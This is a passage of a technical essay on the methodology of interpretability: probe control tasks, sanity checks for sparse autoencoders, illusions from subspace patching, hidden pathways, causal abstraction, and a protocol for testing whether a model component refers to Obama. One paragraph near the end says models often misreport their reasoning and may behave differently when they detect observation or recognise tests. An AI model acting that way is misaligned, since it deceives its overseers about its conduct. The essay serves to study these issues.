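| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type reaches a stated accuracy | A linear probe can read this from layer 3 with little error |
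| 3. Identification | The method recovers the direction itself, apart from its sign and length | The model writes Obama along this direction, and not along one that merely overlaps with it |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | With layer 3 rebuilt from a dictionary containing this direction, the model answers questions about Obama as before |
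| 5. Causal deployment | An intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Without this direction, later layers can't retrieve facts about Obama |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | The account predicts what the model will say when someone adds this direction to a sentence about Biden |

Shi and colleagues don't assume that meeting one level means meeting the earlier ones. For example, a dictionary could meet level 4 but fail level 3 if it reconstructs activations well enough from directions the model doesn't use.

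None of the levels requires evidence about reference. The claim that the direction means "44th president" could reach level 6 on ordinary text, because ordinary text rarely distinguishes the office-holder from the man. A claim about reference therefore needs further tests.

### A probe that learns the answer itself

A probe trained to pick out the names of presidents may find that information in the activations, or it may simply memorise the names. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to tell these two cases apart. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and researchers train the same type of probe to predict the labels. The labels have nothing to do with what the model has learned, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words.

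A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large nonlinear probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe scores 95% and 60%. The linear probe's result is much better evidence about the model, even though its accuracy on the real task is slightly lower.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list other responses to the same problem, such as reporting a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, and say the field never settled on one. Recent studies of entities use controls suited to their methods. Sakata and colleagues substituted random vectors for activations, Morand and colleagues tried to recover random sequences of tokens, and *World Properties without World Models* tested whether a probe needed a language model.

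Control tasks are less useful for testing a claim about one person. A probe for "mentions Obama" has to distinguish one name from others, and it could learn to do that for any randomly chosen name. It would score almost as well on the control task as on the real one, whether or not the model represents Obama himself. To learn more, researchers need prompts that separate references to Obama from uses of his name.

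### Scores that random directions also reach

Sparse autoencoders train without labels, so they have none to memorise. But an SAE has so many latents that some may look meaningful by accident. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs whose decoder directions started out random and had to stay close to where they started, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These are typical scores for the two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

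| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting from a label whether a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads very few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is an intervention that replaces some of the latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A perfect edit would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts.

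Directions kept "near random" can still learn more than the phrase suggests. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Those scores are still surprisingly high, although the encoder was free to learn. The study shows that good scores on these tests are not enough to validate a dictionary, but Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

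Their experiment with artificial data shows more directly how an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. The missed features were mostly rare. Most people are mentioned rarely in text, so an SAE may well miss features that represent them.

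A large dictionary also makes coincidences likely. Suppose a researcher looks for a latent that responds correctly to ten yes-or-no prompts about Obama, and each latent responds at random, with a 50% chance of being correct on each prompt. On average, one latent in 1,024 would respond correctly to all ten, which is 72 of the 73,728 latents in these SAEs for Gemma. The prompts used to choose a latent therefore can't also be the evidence for its content.

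### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that editing part of an activation can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. An intervention that changes the output therefore may not show what the network normally uses.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, a, is 1 when the text is about Obama and −1 when it is about Biden, but later layers ignore it. The second, b, is always 0, but later layers would answer "Honolulu" if it rose to 1. (The model normally gets its answers about both men by some other route.) The activations are then:

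Obama: (1, 0)

Biden: (−1, 0)

A researcher now patches from the Obama text into the Biden text along a direction v of length 1:

new activation = old + (v·source − v·old) v

If v is the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), it reads 0.71 for Obama and −0.71 for Biden. The difference is 1.41, and moving that far along v adds (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and the model outputs Honolulu as Biden's birthplace. The diagonal correlates with Obama because of a and affects the output because of b, which never carried any information about the person. The result still makes it seem that the diagonal carries the person's identity and that the network uses it.

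Patching along b alone changes nothing. Patching along a alone and copying the whole activation both give (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. We can see the mistake from the whole-activation patch, because patching part of the activation has an effect that patching all of it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by adjusting it until patching along it changes the output as desired. They patched between prompts that introduce the names in opposite orders and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell:

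| What they patched | Direction found by DAS | The same direction without its ignored component | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP that contributes little to this task | 47% | 14% | −8% (a stronger preference) |
| The residual stream after that layer | 141% | 128% | 124% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "ignored component" is the part of the direction that the next step multiplies by zero. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation have no effect, which leaves many possible directions like *a*. In the residual stream, one direction also did slightly better than the whole activation, and Makelov and colleagues present other evidence that this direction is genuine. A part that does better than the whole therefore isn't necessarily an illusion,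 but a part that has an effect when the whole has none is more worrying.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along ignored directions, so a correct direction will usually have an ignored component too. Their example is a network with three hidden units, (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides agree that the third unit carries x to the output. Removing the ignored component of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct direction.

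This calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5, so the correct direction passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because only one combination of the three units affects the output, and the remainder points along that combination whichever direction one starts with. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works in a real network.

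Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP intervention that produced the 47% fall changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think the fall matters because three such components together could change the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on new facts. By the same reasoning, a direction trained to turn Biden's birthplace into Obama's may carry only "Honolulu".

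### How often edits use hidden pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit, direction or subcircuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but influences behaviour after an intervention. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how readily a search exploits them. The planted pathways had no effect on any test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which edits depended on them.

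On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model should continue with "he", 81% to 100% of DAS's successful edits got most of their effect from the planted pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway. For subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

On the pronoun task, successful edits that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones, so unusual activations were not a reliable sign of a planted pathway. A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron in those layers to stay within its normal range for prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well for the same three kinds of pathway, with scores from 0.82 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. It often failed for the fourth kind,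 in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Standard edits therefore seldom seem to depend on such neurons, at least for these simple tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its few successes on agreement relied on such neurons. The test also rarely detects abnormal combinations, catching at most 2.6% of the edits that used planted pathways of that kind.

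Another safeguard is to choose parts without looking at their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that share as little information as possible. In the example with a and b, the diagonal and the line perpendicular to it always give the same reading, 0.71 for Obama and −0.71 for Biden. Because they share all their information, this method would not separate them into different subspaces.

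### A mapping flexible enough to fit anything

Sometimes the claim is that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as first identifying the person a question is about and then retrieving a fact about that person. Causal abstraction makes such claims precise by requiring a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable must affect the algorithm's output in the same way that the matching change to the activations affects the network's output.

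To test a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, a researcher uses it to translate an activation into those variables, replaces the value of one variable with its value from another prompt, and translates the result back into an activation. The map therefore has to be reversible. The score is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

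Most studies use rotations as their maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. If nothing restricts the map, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues applies, and *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that solves it. The theorem has four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
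- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second condition explains most of the result. If every prompt has its own activation, the map can work as a lookup table. It pairs each activation with the values the algorithm would have for that prompt, and each edited set of values with an activation that produces the required answer. Such a map would let a researcher seem to find a variable for Obama in a network that only keeps its inputs distinct, because the map would contain the list of prompts about him.

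Flexible maps do this in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used them to align Pythia language models perfectly with an algorithm for the task with two names, even though the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. For one algorithm in a different task, however, even the nonlinear maps scored only about 50%, probably because they weren't powerful enough.

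Restricting the map to rotations restores the difference between trained and untrained networks. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But using only rotations means assuming that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

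The other obvious restriction is to test the map on new inputs, since the theorem doesn't say that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Held-out prompts of the same kind are too weak a test, because Sutter and colleagues used them and random networks still passed. Geiger and colleagues' test is more demanding because it replaces faces with arrows. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights, as a control for causal abstraction similar to random labels for probes.

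### Results that hold only for the prompts tested

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's three types of causal question to match claims to evidence. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to representations of people. A probe that distinguishes prompts about Obama from other prompts supports the claim that whether a prompt is about Obama can be decoded at that layer. An edit that changes the model's answers supports the claim that editing there changes answers to prompts like the ones tested. It doesn't show that the edited part is *the* mechanism, or that the edit will work on other kinds of prompts.

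The third type of question concerns a single case, such as whether a model that said Obama was born in Chicago would have said "Honolulu" had the activation been different. Joshi and colleagues think that researchers mostly can't verify claims about such cases without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for a fully specified edit, because researchers can rerun the same prompt and change only the activation. The difficulty is knowing what the edit changed. To support a claim about content, the edit must change who the text is about and nothing else, as Harding's control condition requires.

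Even the right type of evidence may fit more than one answer. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them.

In Munigety's study of GPT-2, latents for names could still fire in the same pattern when the prompts changed in content or wording, but their effect on the answer became much weaker. A test of firing alone would not have detected this change. More selective latents also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56, so the model doesn't necessarily rely on a latent that responds to only one name.

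### Internal evidence without behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence is too fragile to establish what a model believes or wants. One of their examples is the search for a direction that represents truth. An early probe failed on statements that contained negations. Later probes did better, but "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same statements, so a probe could be tracking either.

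Friedman and Duede also doubt that a probe could distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on. Philosophers tell these apart by varying the circumstances, since acceptance changes with the practical stakes and belief changes with the evidence. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and conclude that researchers should start from behaviour in many settings.

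They describe a 2025 study by Geng and others as a template for such research. The researchers asked language models for their views and then gave them a related choice. For instance, a model might be asked whether to ban single-use plastics and then to choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The researchers found, without looking inside the models, that both stated views and choices shifted after the models debated or read about the subject.

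The best reply uses points that Friedman and Duede concede. Models often give misleading accounts of how they reached an answer, and a model might behave differently if it detects that someone is observing it. If a model can recognise behavioural tests, more of them may not help, but internal evidence might. Friedman and Duede also quote two philosophers on the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein, who say that researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. This overstates the case, since researchers can read every number in an activation and still not know what the activation represents.

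We need internal evidence to tell which part of a network carries a content, because two networks could give identical answers about Obama in every setting even if one used a single neuron for him and the other spread the information across the whole activation. Behaviour matters more for deciding whether the content is really about Obama. Every intervention measures behaviour, but often on only one type of question. Friedman and Duede's argument is a good reason to test many types, which Yetman's standard of robust behaviour also requires.

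### Testing whether a component refers to Obama

Suppose a search finds a component (a neuron, direction or latent) that responds strongly at the last token of "Barack Obama". Before testing it, the researcher should fix the layer, the token position and the cutoff for a response, and set aside prompts that were not used in the search.

The next step is to see when the component responds. It might carry the word "Obama", the office of president, the description that usually fits him (a Democrat raised in Hawaii who won in 2008), or the man himself. Some of the prompts below use an invented history in which Obama became a dentist in Ohio, and a Democrat from Hawaii called Daniel Reed won the 2008 election. The researcher reads the component at the end of the phrase in italics:

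| Prompt | Word | Office | Description | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias: *the author of Dreams from My Father* | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Name absent: *he*, later in a text about Obama | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Namesake: in 1962 the Kenyan student *Barack Obama* arrived at Harvard | yes | no | no | no |
| Same office: *George W. Bush* | no | yes | no | no |
| Invented history: *Obama*, the dentist | yes | no | no | yes |
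| Invented history: *Daniel Reed*, the president | no | yes | yes | no |
| Obama not involved: *the recipe* | no | no | no | no |

The namesake is Obama's father. The clues must come before the name for the component to reflect them. The invented history is the only case that separates the man from the description, just as Luke's false belief about Peano separates Peano from Gödel. If the component gives the wrong response in that case, the model may have failed to process the story correctly, so the researcher should first check that the model can answer questions about who became president in the story.

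A component's responses alone don't show that the model uses it, so the researcher then removes the component by setting it to its average value for other politicians. The test questions should cover Obama's birthplace, family, career and books, in varied wording. The same edit should not change answers about Biden and Bush, and removing a random direction of the same size should have little effect. Replacing the whole activation with its average provides a total loss for comparison. If the model normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, 30 without the whole activation and 45 without the component, the component accounts for 45 of the 60 lost answers, or 75%. A small loss would not prove that the model doesn't use the component, because the same information may reach the answer by another route, as may have happened when Munigety switched off all fifteen latents.

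For insertion, the researcher takes questions about Biden and gives the component the value it usually has for Obama. The strength should stay within the range found in ordinary text. As a wrong-entity control, like the one Yona and colleagues used for entity cells, the researcher inserts the component that the same search found for Angela Merkel, which should produce facts about her and not about Obama. The whole-activation baseline is again essential. Out of 100 answers, the number that change to the right answer for Obama might be:

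| Component inserted | Whole activation copied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | The component carries much of what distinguishes Obama from Biden |
| 5 | 80 | Most of that information is elsewhere in the activation, or spread across it |
| 60 | 5 | The edit may be using a hidden pathway |
| 5 | 5 | The model doesn't rely on this layer and token position |

Even in the first case, it's worth repeating the test with later neurons held within their normal ranges, as Liu and Chen did.

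Which answers change matters as much as how many change. If only the birthplace changes, the component probably carries a birthplace. If the birthplace, the wife and the books all change together, and the component also follows the dentist and not President Reed, then it functions as a name for Obama inside the model.
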